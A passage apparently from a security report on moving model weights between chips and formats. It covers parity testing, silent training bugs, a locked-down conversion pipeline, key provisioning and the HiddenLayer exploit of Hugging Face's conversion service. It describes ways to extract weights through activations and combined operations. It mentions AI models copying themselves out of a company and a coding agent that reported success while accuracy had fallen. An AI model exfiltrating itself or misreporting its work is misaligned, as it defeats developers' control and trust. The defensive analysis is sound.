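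The tester would next give reference inputs to each operation inside layer 3. If the errors in normalization and matrix products are near their normal noise level but the activation function's error is far above its own, the compiler may have replaced the exponential function with a crude approximation.

### Where small errors become large

A difference within the tolerance can still change which token is chosen when the top two are nearly tied. Between 16 and 32, adjacent bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so logits of 20.00 and 20.05 both round to 20, and the choice depends on how the software breaks ties. AWS's reports plot the gap between the two highest logits so engineers can compare it with the spacing between adjacent numbers in the format. A changed token is probably harmless if the gap is smaller than that spacing, but suspicious if it is much larger.

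In mixture-of-experts models, a near-tie in the router can send a token to a different expert, whose output may be very different. Fuadi and colleagues measured this in OLMoE, an open model that routes each token to 8 of 64 experts in each layer. On the A100 and the MI210, the router selected the same eight experts for 99.5 percent of tokens in the first layer, but for only 82 to 85 percent in the last three layers. In a sample of first-layer disagreements, 65 percent occurred where the scores of the eighth- and ninth-ranked experts were at most one bfloat16 step apart.

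AWS can test whether routing explains an error by inserting the reference run's router values into the model while it runs on the new chip. Both platforms then choose the same experts, so any error that remains has another cause.

Long answers give rare differences more chances to occur. Fuadi and colleagues compared OLMoE with Jais, an Arabic and English model with eight billion parameters:

| Agreement between NVIDIA and AMD | Jais | OLMoE |
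|---|---|---|
| Logits identical in every bit | 9.3% | 14.2% |
| Same top token for the same preceding text | 98.8% | 99.85% |
| Complete answers identical | 93.5% | 34.4% |
| Average answer length | 12.5 tokens | 1,024 tokens |

OLMoE agreed more often at each token but far less often over a whole answer. If its disagreements were independent, about 21 percent of the 1,024-token answers would match. The observed share is higher, probably because the disagreements cluster in certain answers.

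A single value that overflows can ruin the entire output. One feed-forward activation in Jais reaches about 120,000, which is too large for float16. When the researchers switched the AMD system to float16, Jais produced infinite or undefined results, while the other three models ran without trouble. Test prompts that don't trigger a rare large activation would miss this kind of fault.

Raising precision only on the new chip doesn't always bring its outputs closer to the old chip's. Running OLMoE in float32 on the AMD system lowered agreement on first-layer experts from 99.5 to 92.9 percent, because the NVIDIA system still rounded to bfloat16. With float32 on both, 98.4 percent of answers were identical. For Jais, float32 on the AMD system reduced the squared logit error by 43 percent but took three times as long. Leaving only the feed-forward networks in bfloat16 kept 94 percent of that reduction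 and took 1.3 times the original running time.

### Gradients and loss curves

If the new chip will also train the model, the test has to cover the backward pass and the optimizer. Engineers often compare loss curves, but these react slowly to faults. The embedding fault that TTrace located took 4,000 training steps, or 6 hours and 40 minutes of computing, to move the loss by 3 percent. TTrace found it in one step and 54 seconds. The program detected 11 known silent bugs in NVIDIA's training software and three new ones, all of which NVIDIA confirmed. They included gradients that GPUs failed to combine and a loss scaled by the wrong factor.

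Wen and colleagues found even stronger evidence that a falling loss proves little. Plumbline uncovered 61 problems in three training programs and five newly released models, all on NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Of these, 32 raised no error, and at least 16 of those 32 occurred in runs that passed a check for stable training.

In one case, a converter transposed a square matrix in each of a layer's 32 experts while loading gpt-oss-20b. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, but the loss then fell as usual, and the run passed the stability check because that check doesn't test how high the loss is. In another case, eight-way tensor parallelism multiplied some gradients by eight. In a third, the optimizer updated bfloat16 weights directly, without a 32-bit master copy, and 92 percent of the sampled weights that should have changed stayed the same.

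Plumbline therefore checks a single training step in parts. It compares the gradients of each group of layers with a float32 run on a CPU, then recalculates the loss and the optimizer's update from the gradients and logits that the training program produced. This works only where a trusted second implementation exists. The tested versions of Hugging Face's library did not include one for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so Plumbline gave no verdict on that model's layers.

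### Huawei's comparison tools

Huawei's counterpart for its Ascend accelerators is MindStudio Probe (msProbe), which MindStudio released as open source on December 31, 2025. The tool records the inputs and outputs of functions and modules in both the forward and backward passes. Engineers make one recording on a CPU or GPU and another on the Ascend chip, and the tool compares them, as MindStudio's *Precision Comparison in PyTorch* explains. MindStudio's *Comparison of Dump Data Precision for Offline Models* lists the results for each operation, including an optional overflow flag.

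One of its measures, according to Ascend, is the share of values with a relative error below 0.1 percent. Neighboring bfloat16 numbers differ by at least about 0.4 percent, so if both recordings are in bfloat16, this measure counts little more than exact matches, and a low score would be normal for a correct port.

msProbe can also work in the other direction, from single operations upward. A preliminary check creates a test for each function that the model uses and compares the chip's result with set limits. It has a mode that uses random data, so engineers can find many faulty operations before any real weights reach the new chip. Random data rarely contains the extreme activations that caused the overflow in Jais, however, so a test with the real model is still necessary.

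### What published ports found

Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026), in *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, port ten research projects from NVIDIA GPUs to Google TPUs. The main experiments were small enough for a single accelerator. Of 70 attempts to run the ported programs, 53 failed, and 26 of those failures raised no error. In the end, eight of the ten ports preserved the result the original project was meant to show.

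Before each full run, the agent compared a short GPU run with a short TPU run. It had to ask permission to continue if the average loss near the end differed by more than 5 percent or the test score by more than one point. These fixed limits sometimes flagged acceptable differences, and the agent failed to stop for silent changes in behavior.

In one case, a project ran on four chips without an error and the agent reported success, but accuracy had fallen from 86.53 to 84.89 percent. This happened because the project's training library clipped the gradients on each chip before averaging them. Clipping shrinks gradients above a set size. Suppose the limit is 1 and two chips have gradients of 4 and −2. Averaging first gives 1, which needs no clipping. Clipping first gives 1 and −1, which average to 0. Every layer could be correct and the model would still train differently, so engineers need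 to test on the number of chips they intend to use.

A port can pass the numerical comparison without using the new chip. PyTorch/XLA, the software that most of these projects used, may silently run unsupported operations on the CPU. Sun and colleagues therefore checked separately where each computation ran.

The amount of new code is a poor guide to how much testing a port needs. Pazienza ported AlphaFold 3 to TPUs by adding seven lines, but the top-ranked structure still differed between chips in about a fifth of predictions. Fuadi and colleagues cite MindVL as an example of a larger port. Chen and colleagues (2025) trained this text-and-image model on Ascend chips and compared its forward-pass precision and training loss with those of NVIDIA-based software.

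### When the training and inference programs disagree

In reinforcement learning, a port of the inference program alone can affect training, because it can change the mismatch between that program's token probabilities and the trainer's. For an answer of $L$ tokens, the two programs' probabilities for the whole answer differ by the factor

$$\prod_{i=1}^{L}\frac{p_{\text{train},i}}{p_{\text{inference},i}}=\exp\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(\ln p_{\text{train},i}-\ln p_{\text{inference},i}\right)\right).$$

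Suppose the log probabilities differ by 0.01 at every token of a 1,000-token answer. If the signs are random, the differences largely cancel, and the probability of the whole answer typically changes by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction. If the signs are all the same, the factor is about 22,000. A small error with a consistent sign is therefore far more harmful than random rounding of the same size. The average signed difference in log probability would distinguish the two, but a tolerance for single tokens does not.

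Fuadi and colleagues cite several proposed remedies. Qi and colleagues (2025) switch to float16, whose finer rounding reduces the mismatch, although a model like Jais would overflow in float16. Ma and colleagues (2025) align the routers of the two programs so that a mixture-of-experts model trains with the same experts that generated the answer. Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the mismatch as an optimization problem and change the learning-rate schedule.

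A similar mismatch affects distillation, in which a small student model learns from a larger teacher's token probabilities. Fuadi and colleagues trained two students identically, except that one teacher ran on NVIDIA hardware and the other on AMD. The students gave different answers to 431 questions (3.1 percent) on a standard knowledge test, and their accuracy differed by 0.2 points. Shuffling the training data differently had a larger effect, changing 2,445 answers. But engineers choose and record the shuffling, while on a shared cluster they may not know which chip the teacher used.

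## Can an audited, fixed pipeline do this work safely?

A company could do all three jobs with a fixed pipeline, a set of programs that it reviews and signs in advance and runs only inside the protected setup. Engineers could start these programs but not change them, read the weights or decide where the results go. The pipeline would have to produce correct results and keep the weights secret. Hashes and layer comparisons check only for correctness, since a program can write a perfect checkpoint and still send a second copy elsewhere.

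### One design for three jobs

Such a pipeline could have four parts:

1. A request service accepts a short form and rejects anything that doesn't fit it.
2. A worker does the job. It starts from a clean copy of the signed software each time, can read one checkpoint and write to one storage location, and has no other connections.
3. A checker, which a different team wrote and which runs on a different machine, verifies the output.
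4. A report gate sends the engineer one message of fixed length and format.

A request might look like this:

```
job:         convert
checkpoint:  run-41/step-200000
target:      inference-32-gpu
format:      bfloat16
```

To reshard the trillion-parameter model's 14 TB checkpoint, the worker reads the index, matches the old shards to the new layout and copies the numbers. The checker hashes the new tensors in fixed blocks and compares the root hash with the one the training program signed when it saved the checkpoint. The report consists of the root hash and a pass or fail result, 33 bytes in all.

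For a conversion, the worker drops the optimizer state, renames and splits the tensors, rounds them to bfloat16 and writes a 2 TB file. The checker uses its own code to derive the expected file from the original and requires every bit to match, including the header. A signed inference program then loads the file and runs a fixed set of prompts, which can expose a wrong setting that leaves the weights intact. The file goes to storage that only the approved inference program can decrypt.

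For a parity test, one worker runs the model on the trusted platform and another runs it on the new chip. A comparison program inside the protected setup receives each layer's output from both, calculates the error measures and deletes the outputs. The job creates no checkpoint, and the report contains a few numbers per layer.

The exact checks would also stop a tampered converter from planting a backdoor (hidden behavior that a chosen input triggers) in a resharded or rounded model, because a single altered bit would fail the check. Protection is weaker for 4-bit conversions in which the checker accepts the converter's choice of scale factors. In every case, secrecy depends on cutting off the worker's other connections.

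### What the user may choose

The form offers choices from short lists. Free-form options would give back some of the access that the pipeline is supposed to remove.

| Setting | What the user picks | What a free-form option would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | An entry in the company's register | Submitting a file built to attack the converter |
| Layout | One of the approved layouts | Putting a chosen weight in a shard of its own |
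| Number format | A format with a fixed rounding rule | Applying any function to the weights |
| Tensor mapping | Nothing, since it comes with the model family | Running new code on the weights |
| Destination | Nothing, since it follows from the target | Writing a copy outside approved storage |
| Test prompts and tolerance | A reviewed test with fixed limits | Probing the model with chosen inputs |

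Even letting users set the tolerance freely could leak information, because they could repeat a test with different limits and use the pass or fail results to narrow down the exact difference. Each result can halve the remaining range, so about 16 runs would determine a 16-bit number.

A short list of approved layouts also makes complete testing possible. Twenty layouts give 400 combinations of old and new layout, and engineers can test them all with dummy weights outside the protected setup.

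Thiergart and colleagues count AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company among the possible insiders. A fixed form would restrict an AI agent as much as it would an engineer, although the SL5 draft doesn't yet include measures specifically against that threat.

### Approving the code once

At ByteDance's rate of about 190 resharding cases a day, an executive who spent ten minutes on each approval would need almost 32 hours to get through one day's requests. Two people approving every case would spend about 11,600 hours in six months. Two reviewers who instead spent a full week on each monthly release of the pipeline would spend 480 hours over the same period.

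Many of ByteDance's cases probably involved small models that need no such protection. But a single reinforcement-learning run, like the Kimi K2 example, can deliver thousands of copies of a very large model. Approving the code also lets reviewers examine what the program will do with the weights, which they can't learn from the checkpoint name and target they see when approving a single job. A company would still have to decide whether one approval may cover a long series of copies, which RAND leaves open.

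ByteCheckpoint shows that a few shared components can serve many teams. Wan and colleagues describe an interface with one function for saving and one for loading. The user supplies the checkpoint path, the training framework's name and some performance settings. Each framework has a planner that translates its layout into a common plan, and the same engine then moves the data for every framework.

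However, ByteCheckpoint runs inside each team's own program, which holds the weights in memory afterwards, so the shared interface saves work but doesn't restrict access. ByteDance's older scripts were closer to a fixed pipeline because they ran as separate jobs, which means a company has to trust only a small program. Resharding at load time avoids storing a second copy of the checkpoint, but it requires trust in the whole training or inference program.

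### What a parity report exports

Consider a model with 80 layers whose vectors have 8,192 numbers of 2 bytes each. For every token, the layer outputs take up

$$80\times 8{,}192\times 2\approx 1.3\ \text{MB}.$$

The comparison program could replace them with five 4-byte statistics per layer, such as the maximum error and the overall relative error. The table gives the size of a report on 1,000 tokens and the time needed to send it at RAND's example rate of 400 KB an hour.

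| Exported data | Size | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All layer outputs | 1.3 GB | 137 days |
| Five statistics per layer for every token | 1.6 MB | 4 hours |
| Five statistics per layer for the whole test | 1.6 KB | 14 seconds |

The smallest report is enough to find the first faulty layer. To find the faulty token as well, the pipeline could include the position of the largest error in each layer, which adds 320 bytes at 4 bytes per layer.

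Exporting full outputs would be unsafe even if there were no size limit, because they can reveal the weights. Much of a language model consists of linear operations that multiply an input vector by a matrix. For the small matrix $W$ from the first section, the input (1, 0) gives the first row, (1, 2, 3, 4). The input (1, 10) gives (51, 62, 73, 84). Subtracting the first result from the second and dividing by 10 gives the other row, (5, 6, 7, 8), so two input-output pairs reveal the whole matrix.

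In general, if the rows of $X$ are the inputs and the rows of $Y$ the outputs, then

$$Y=XW\quad\Rightarrow\quad W=X^{-1}Y,$$

provided that there are as many inputs as $W$ has rows and no input is a combination of the others. A matrix with 8,192 rows needs 8,192 such inputs, which one long document might supply. Rounding makes the result less exact, but extra tokens help to average out the errors.

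The output of a complete layer is harder to use this way, because it also depends on nonlinear steps. But debugging programs like those from AWS and Huawei can record the inputs and outputs of individual modules, and many modules are plain matrix multiplications. For a square matrix of this size, the recorded outputs take up 134 MB, the same as the matrix itself. A thief would save no space by taking activations instead of weights, but could pass them off as debugging data. The safest rule is to compare activations inside the protected setup and treat any export of them like an export of weights.

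### An attack on a public conversion service

A pipeline concentrates risk, because one program reads every weight and many teams depend on it. *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* (2024), by the AI security company HiddenLayer, describes this risk in a public service that converted PyTorch models into safetensors files. Anyone could enter the name of any public model, and the service would convert it and propose the new file to the model's owner through an automated account.

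Hugging Face's conversion service was supposed to protect people from malicious pickle files, but it had to open those files to convert them, and it did so in a way that let hidden code run. HiddenLayer showed that a malicious model could take over the machine that converted it. An attacker could then have stolen the service account's credentials and proposed changes to any model on the site in Hugging Face's name. In a replica of the service, the researchers also showed that code from one job could stay active and interfere with later ones. They say they did not take the credentials or tamper with anyone's models.

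The account had made 42,657 contributions by then, and organizations including Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in the Google model it discusses, but it raises the possibility that someone had already exploited the service.

Trail of Bits had reported the weakness in the underlying script almost a year earlier, in its *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (Dahlgren et al., 2023), and accepted the added warning as a fix. The warning helped people who ran the script by hand, but it couldn't protect the hosted service, which used the same unsafe loading function and ran without anyone watching.

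HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the problem before publication so that Hugging Face could close the service or add safeguards, but the article doesn't describe a fix. According to Hugging Face's *text-generation-inference documentation*, the company's inference server no longer converts pickle files automatically, as of version 2.0, unless its operator sets a flag to trust outside code. The documentation advises people who don't trust a model's author to use the online conversion service. This keeps the file off their own machines, but the service still has to handle it safely.

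The attack explains several features of the design above. A clean worker for each job would have stopped code from staying active between jobs, and a worker without outside connections couldn't have sent credentials to an attacker. The public service also compared the sizes of the old and new files as a safety check. The model's code could switch this check off because it ran in the same program that opened the untrusted model, and not on another machine that the code couldn't reach.

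Internal pipelines carry a similar risk when engineers convert downloaded models for further training. The SL5 draft requires all outside data to stay in a physically separate staging area until it passes screening. A company should therefore convert downloaded models there, on machines that never handle its own secret weights.

### Dependencies and the build process

An attacker who can't change a running converter may try to change the software that goes into it. Trail of Bits found that users could install safetensors alongside an old version of the machine-learning framework PaddlePaddle that had a critical flaw allowing attackers to run code. The auditors recommended excluding vulnerable versions and scanning for them automatically. A converter can leave out both PyTorch and PaddlePaddle, because copying byte ranges and rounding float32 numbers require neither. A small program without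 them would be much easier to review.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, gives similar advice for programs that decrypt weights. It recommends starting from an empty software image and adding only the libraries that the program needs. It also warns that the build environment, where a compiler turns source code into the finished program, is an attractive target. If someone had tampered with the compiler, reviewers could approve harmless source code and still sign a program that leaks the weights. As an example of poor practice, the paper cites a 2016 security talk about build tools that were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, which would have let an attacker on the network replace them.

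One defense is a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces exactly the same program. Two teams can then build the converter on separate machines and compare the results bit by bit. If the build isn't reproducible, analysts can compare the finished program with its source code, which takes more work. Thiergart and colleagues warn that when companies use language models to review code, an attacker may write code designed to mislead the model.

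The signing key needs as much protection as the program, since anyone who controls it can make the pipeline accept new code. The SL5 draft suggests splitting this kind of authority cryptographically, so that no one person holds enough of the secret to act alone.

### How a converter gets the decryption key

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also explain how to prepare a model so that only an approved program can decrypt it, a step they call model provisioning. The company encrypts the weights and stores the key in a key management system. The inference program obtains the key as follows:

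1. The program starts in an isolated environment and creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private.
2. The hardware issues a signed statement, called an attestation, which contains a hash of the program and its public key.
3. The key management system checks the signature and looks up the program's hash in its list of approved programs.
4. It encrypts the weights' key with the program's public key, so only that running program can recover it.

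A reference architecture from NVIDIA uses the same principle to deliver encrypted models to machines that a customer controls. The developer keeps control of the weights, while the customer chooses the inputs and decides where the outputs go.

The Pattern Labs and Anthropic scheme covers only inference and normally starts with a finished model. Conversion happens earlier, when the weights may still exist in readable form. Encrypting the final file doesn't protect a readable copy that the converter left behind. For the most sensitive models, the paper suggests either hardening the training servers and destroying the readable copy as soon as an encrypted one exists, or doing the training and provisioning inside an isolated environment.

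A fixed pipeline could apply the key procedure twice. The key management system would release the original checkpoint's key to the approved converter. The converter would then encrypt its output with a new key, which the system would release only to the approved inference program. Engineers would never hold either key.

Where the key management system runs affects who can get around these rules. If it runs in an ordinary cloud account, an attacker who takes over an administrator's account can add themselves to the list of approved users and decrypt the weights. Running it on the company's own machine avoids that risk, but the company then has to build it securely and protect the connection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's Levels 4 and 5 effectively require the system to run inside the isolated environment itself. That complicates conversion, because the converter and the inference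 program have separate environments and would have to verify each other before passing on a key.

The paper also suggests keeping the key system offline except when a program needs it. This could work for a few releases a year, but at 190 jobs a day a request would arrive every seven or eight minutes.

If the company finds a flaw in one version of the converter and releases another, the key system has to stop accepting the flawed version. Otherwise, an attacker could run it, pass the attestation check and exploit the flaw. If old checkpoints still depend on an old converter, the company would do better to convert its archive once and then withdraw that converter's access.

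Encrypted copies also carry a risk, because a thief could keep one for years and later steal the key or break the encryption. The pipeline should therefore delete unused converted copies and give each new copy its own key.

### Combining approved operations

Even if every program in the pipeline is safe on its own, a user may be able to combine them to extract weights. Suppose one program imports checkpoints and another reports the largest difference between two checkpoints. A user could import a checkpoint that is all zeros except for a 1,000 in one position, then compare it with the secret model. If the secret model's weight in that position is 0.25 and its other weights are small, the largest difference is 999.75, which reveals the weight.

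At 190 reports a day, copying a trillion weights this way would take about 14 million years. The pipeline can still easily prevent such copying by comparing two checkpoints only when a signed record shows that one came from the other.

The problem is more serious inside an AI chip, where the host computer can issue a huge number of small operations quickly. For example, an approved copying operation that normally moves the model's answer to an output area could move part of a weight matrix instead if a compromised host gave it the wrong address. Thiergart and colleagues say that current chips lack mechanisms to prevent such combinations, but see promise in two approaches.

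In one approach, the chip's built-in software accepts operations only in an approved order. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for AI chips, does this and also makes the chip control access to its own memory, so the system doesn't have to trust the host's CPU. The other approach merges many operations into a few larger kernels, which reviewers check both individually and in combination. This doesn't require help from the chip's manufacturer, but the company may have to do more complicated engineering.

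A fixed order would suit resharding and conversion well, since they repeat the same few steps for every tensor. Parity tests are harder to protect. Testers want to see intermediate results, which merged kernels may never write to memory. Some recording tools also run operations one at a time under the host's control, and both approaches try to remove that control. The approved program would have to include the recording and comparison steps from the start.

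### Confidential computing in 2026

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer confidential computing on CPUs in their clouds. AI chips are separate devices, so the protection must also cover them and the data sent to them. A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic describes two ways to do this. Chips such as NVIDIA's H100 can isolate their own memory, exchange encrypted data with the CPU and attest to the software they run. If a chip lacks these features, the hardware can reserve it for the protected program on the CPU. The paper calls this second method "not airtight" because the data travels to the chip unencrypted.

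The newer chips also have gaps. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell generation still depends on a protected environment on the CPU to isolate its memory and verify its code. The SL5 draft calls for the chip to do both itself, so that a compromised host can't interfere. Vendors also exclude physical attacks from the threats their products are supposed to withstand, while RAND expects protection against them at Levels 4 and 5.

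Weights must be readable while a chip computes with them, so anyone who can reach the hardware could try to read them from its cores and memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also mention cold boot attacks, which recover data that remains in memory chips briefly after the power goes off. The SL5 draft calls for chips that detect tampering and can erase their data in response. Until such chips exist, guards, locked racks and a rule against entering alone have to make up for the missing protection.

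When a model is spread across many chips, the links between the chips also need protection. The SL5 draft requires encryption on those links, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave them out of their analysis. VentureBeat reports on rack-wide encryption in NVIDIA's newer Rubin generation. It also cites a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and IDC, a market-research company. In that survey, 18 percent of organizations used confidential computing in production and 57 percent were running pilots. These figures cover organizations in general, and the consortium promotes the technology.

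The three jobs depend on AI chips to different degrees. Resharding and simple rounding can run entirely on CPUs, one tensor at a time, so neither requires better AI chips. But CPUs are also vulnerable to physical attacks, including cold boot attacks.

Resharding might not require decryption. If the training program encrypted each fixed block of a tensor separately, a resharding program could move whole encrypted blocks without holding the key. This would work only if the new layout never cut through a block. With 32 KB blocks, it would add less than 0.1 percent to the size of a checkpoint. But rounding requires the program to calculate with the numbers. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for inference at the necessary scale and speed.

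A parity test has to load the real weights onto the new chip, whose security features may be as untested as its arithmetic. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) points out that AI companies now use chips from several vendors, each with its own security design, and that weights are only as safe as the weakest design. Anthropic, for example, uses chips from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA. The SL5 draft requires companies to test a sample of new accelerators before accepting them, to check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. Engineers should run these tests, and parity tests with dummy weights, before loading a real model onto the chip.

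### A data center with fixed software

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes applying the same idea to an entire building. It describes facilities that would protect trained models at Level 5. Each facility would divide its system into separate parts and connect them with data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components and the rules for exchanging data between parts.

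Comer and Young (2026) explain the reasoning behind such a design in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. They first list the losses that the facility must prevent, then remove every process step and feature it can do without. They chose fixed software, no networking, specially built equipment, tight limits on what may enter the building and very few staff on site. The facility doesn't have to be available all the time, and its users have to accept delays. Comer and Young see limited promise in the usual approach of adding security controls to general-purpose systems.

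Their reasoning also applies to a converter. A program that can only copy, rename and round tensors gives an attacker less to exploit than a general Python environment with a long list of forbidden actions. But the proposed data centers run finished models, so a company would probably convert a model elsewhere and bring in the result. Since the data center's software is fixed, the converted file would have to match the format that software expects exactly. The conversion pipeline would also need protection comparable to the data center's, or a thief could steal the weights before they arrived.

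RAND acknowledges that fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access make these data centers unsuitable for general use. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. RAND believes companies could build them with proven technology, but the next step is detailed design and prototyping, so the proposal doesn't yet offer any operating experience.

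Evidence from working systems is also incomplete. Wan and colleagues measured how fast ByteCheckpoint runs in production, but not how well it resists theft. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list design principles and risks without reporting tests of a complete system. Anthropic describes confidential inference as one part of its effort to secure its models. None of these sources measures how much time a locked-down pipeline would add to each job, or how often engineers would have to ask for an exception.

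## What happens when the pipeline fails or meets a new model or chip?

The strongest objection to a fixed pipeline is that it will soon be out of date. Architectures, training libraries and chips change within months, and an approved program works only with the versions it was written for. When it fails, someone may have to inspect the checkpoint to find out why, and the company would again be giving engineers direct access to the weights.

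### Formats that stopped loading

Megatron Core 0.14, which NVIDIA released in early October 2025, dropped the field that older optimizer states depend on. The release notes don't mention the optimizer states, and the one breaking change they list is in another part of the library. NVIDIA at first documented states saved before 0.14 as no longer loadable and offered no remedy. It now recommends a workaround that uses a dummy training job, but this requires version 0.15, which came out in early December. The newer instructions also include states saved with 0.14 among those that won't load directly, which contradicts the earlier documentation.

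The remedy would also fail a strict check that the hashes match before and after. NVIDIA's example command runs one training step before it saves, which normally changes both the weights and Adam's averages. A learning rate of zero would keep the weights the same, but the new gradient would still change the averages. A pipeline would need a special rule for this job, such as comparing the weights exactly and repeating the step on a second machine to check the averages.

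In version 0.17, NVIDIA planned a new default method for saving checkpoints in the background, and it intends to remove the old method. The new one needs a separate package, which a company would have to review. Version 0.18 added support for holding weights in the 4-bit NVFP4 format during data-parallel training, according to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's converter, Megatron Bridge, came with a guide to migrating from an earlier framework and another to adding a new model, according to its release notes.

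Other libraries have similar gaps. DeepSpeed's universal converter changes layouts but doesn't translate between model families or different tensor names. Some older expert checkpoints use the same file-name pattern as newer ones but different names inside, and they need "a separate model-specific migration step". Software for a new chip may have no converter. An early release of AWS's training library for its own AI chips, shortly after December 2023, saved checkpoints in shards, and users had to write a script to combine them.

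Fixed programs often break, but in each of these cases the new software lacks a description of the data, such as a field, a name or a rule for joining pieces. An engineer can use file headers, source code and error messages to work out what is missing, without knowing the value of any weight. The repair requires a change to approved code. At Level 3, RAND wants at least two people to approve such a change and security staff to review it, which "may introduce a significant delay", though RAND doesn't estimate how long. A company can avoid some of this delay by testing new library versions before adopting them and keeping the old ones approved until it has converted its archive.

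### Testing on substitute weights

Engineers can write and debug most of the new code on weights that don't need protecting. A full-size model filled with random numbers has the same tensor names, shapes and memory requirements as the real one. A small model with the same structure runs in seconds on an ordinary machine. An open model of the same architecture, if one exists, produces sensible text, so engineers can check whether the new code makes its answers worse.

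In *MoE Pretraining*, Xin (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models with 25 to 117 million parameters under different layouts. Each job began with a self-test on a tiny model divided among four processes. The test saved a checkpoint under one layout, loaded it under another and confirmed that every weight and optimizer value was unchanged. It also checked that the gradients matched those of a single process to within 0.01 percent, and that repeating three optimizer steps gave bit-identical results. The tiny model would be worthless to a thief, but testing with it ran the code that the later runs depended on.

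Open models can also expose faults in a chip's software. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) compares language models on the CPUs, GPUs and dedicated AI processors (NPUs) of mobile devices. The best 4-bit versions had nearly the same perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, on all three. But on one NPU path in llama.cpp, a popular program for running open models, perplexity rose above 1,000, so the output was useless. The same files gave consistent results on the CPU and GPU. Anyone could have found this fault with a downloaded model.

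The substitute has to resemble the real model in the ways that affect the test. A shortened attention head can hide a wrong reordering, as the rotary embedding example showed, and a compiler may choose different kernels for smaller matrices. It is safest to test the tiny model first and then a full-size one with random weights. Reviewers then sign the code, the pipeline runs it on the real weights, and the hash comparison catches any rearrangement error the substitutes missed.

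### Faults that depend on the real values

A program that only moves bytes treats every weight alike, so random numbers test it as well as real weights do. Rounding to bfloat16 is almost as easy to test without real weights, because engineers can try every possible input. Substitutes for real weights become less reliable when a program has to run the model, as in a parity test or a conversion that chooses scale factors from sample text.

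| Fault | Do random weights expose it? | Does an open model of the same architecture? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name, shape, order or padding | Yes | Yes |
| Compiler bug tied to certain tensor sizes | Usually, at full size | Usually, if the sizes match |
| Overflow from a very large activation | Rarely | Only if its own activations are as large |
| Bad scale factors in a low-precision conversion | No | In part |
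| Near-ties between experts | Yes, but not their true frequency | Roughly |

Training gives a transformer a few activation coordinates that can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than the typical one, mostly at the first token. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, found that which coordinates these are depends on chance. In three versions of the open model Pythia-410m that differ only in their random seed, the three largest were coordinates 357, 130 and 966 in the first, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. Their size also depends on the training settings. In a 51-million-parameter model, the peak was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the weight decay (a setting that steadily shrinks weights), so a quarter of the decay would give a peak about twice as high. An open twin of a secret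 model would therefore probably have its largest activations at different coordinates and with different sizes.

This matters most when many numbers share one scale. Suppose a converter stores activations as whole numbers from −127 to 127 and sets the scale by the largest activation it observed. If the largest was 6.35, each step is 0.05, and an activation of 0.8 is stored exactly as 16 steps. If a single outlier reached 1,270, each step is 10, and 0.8 rounds to zero. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes this loss of resolution as a known problem of low-precision inference. In one scheme covered by *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?*, 262,144 activations share a single scale.

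Vendors' tools also choose these scales differently. *Is INT8 Portable?* (2026) compares two converters on the same image model. The one from the chipmaker DEEPX put more of the network into 8-bit form and still lost less accuracy. The paper attributes the difference to the calibrator, the part that sets the scales. The other tool's calibrator used the largest value found in 100 sample images, so one unusual image could distort the scale for the rest. A recipe that works on an open model with one vendor's tool may therefore fail on the secret model with another's, and only a run on the real weights would show whether it does. The calibrator can still run inside the protected setup without showing anyone the values.

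Expert routing is the other weak spot, because the router often scores experts almost equally. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that in two trained open models, with 64 and 128 experts, the last expert chosen scored less than 0.1 above the first one left out in 62 to 79 percent of routing decisions.

Random weights also produce near-ties. Xin counted them in the first 32 training steps, when the weights were still close to random, using a stricter definition that scales the gap to the spread of each token's scores. Near-ties made up 2.7 percent of routing decisions with 8 experts and 23.3 percent with 64, although the models were the same size overall. A substitute with fewer experts than the real model would make the real model's routing look more stable than it is.

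### Finding the cause from outside

When a fault appears only with the real weights, the easiest next step is to have the pipeline report more statistics. For an 80-layer model, the largest activation in each layer and its coordinate's index take up 640 bytes, or six seconds of output at RAND's example rate of 400 KB an hour. If one of these activations is 120,000 and the new chip uses float16, the engineer has found the overflow. McClendon and colleagues found the same three leading coordinates in ten unrelated passages of text, so a few prompts may be enough to locate the main outliers. Counting how often each of bfloat16's 256 exponents occurs in each layer shows how close the activations come to a format's limits. These counts take up 82 KB, or 12 minutes of output.

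To test whether routing is at fault, a comparison program can reuse the reference run's choice of experts. AWS does something similar between chips, as do Ma and colleagues between inference and training in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025). *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* describes a similar experiment on compressed models, with all the router scores replaced. Routing accounted for 48 to 66 percent of the changed tokens at 8 bits, but only 7 to 15 percent at 4 bits, where other errors dominated. The test's result is a single percentage, whereas the full record of choices for 1,000 tokens would take 1.9 MB, or almost five hours of output. That figure assumes the format that *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes and a model with 60 expert layers and eight experts per token.

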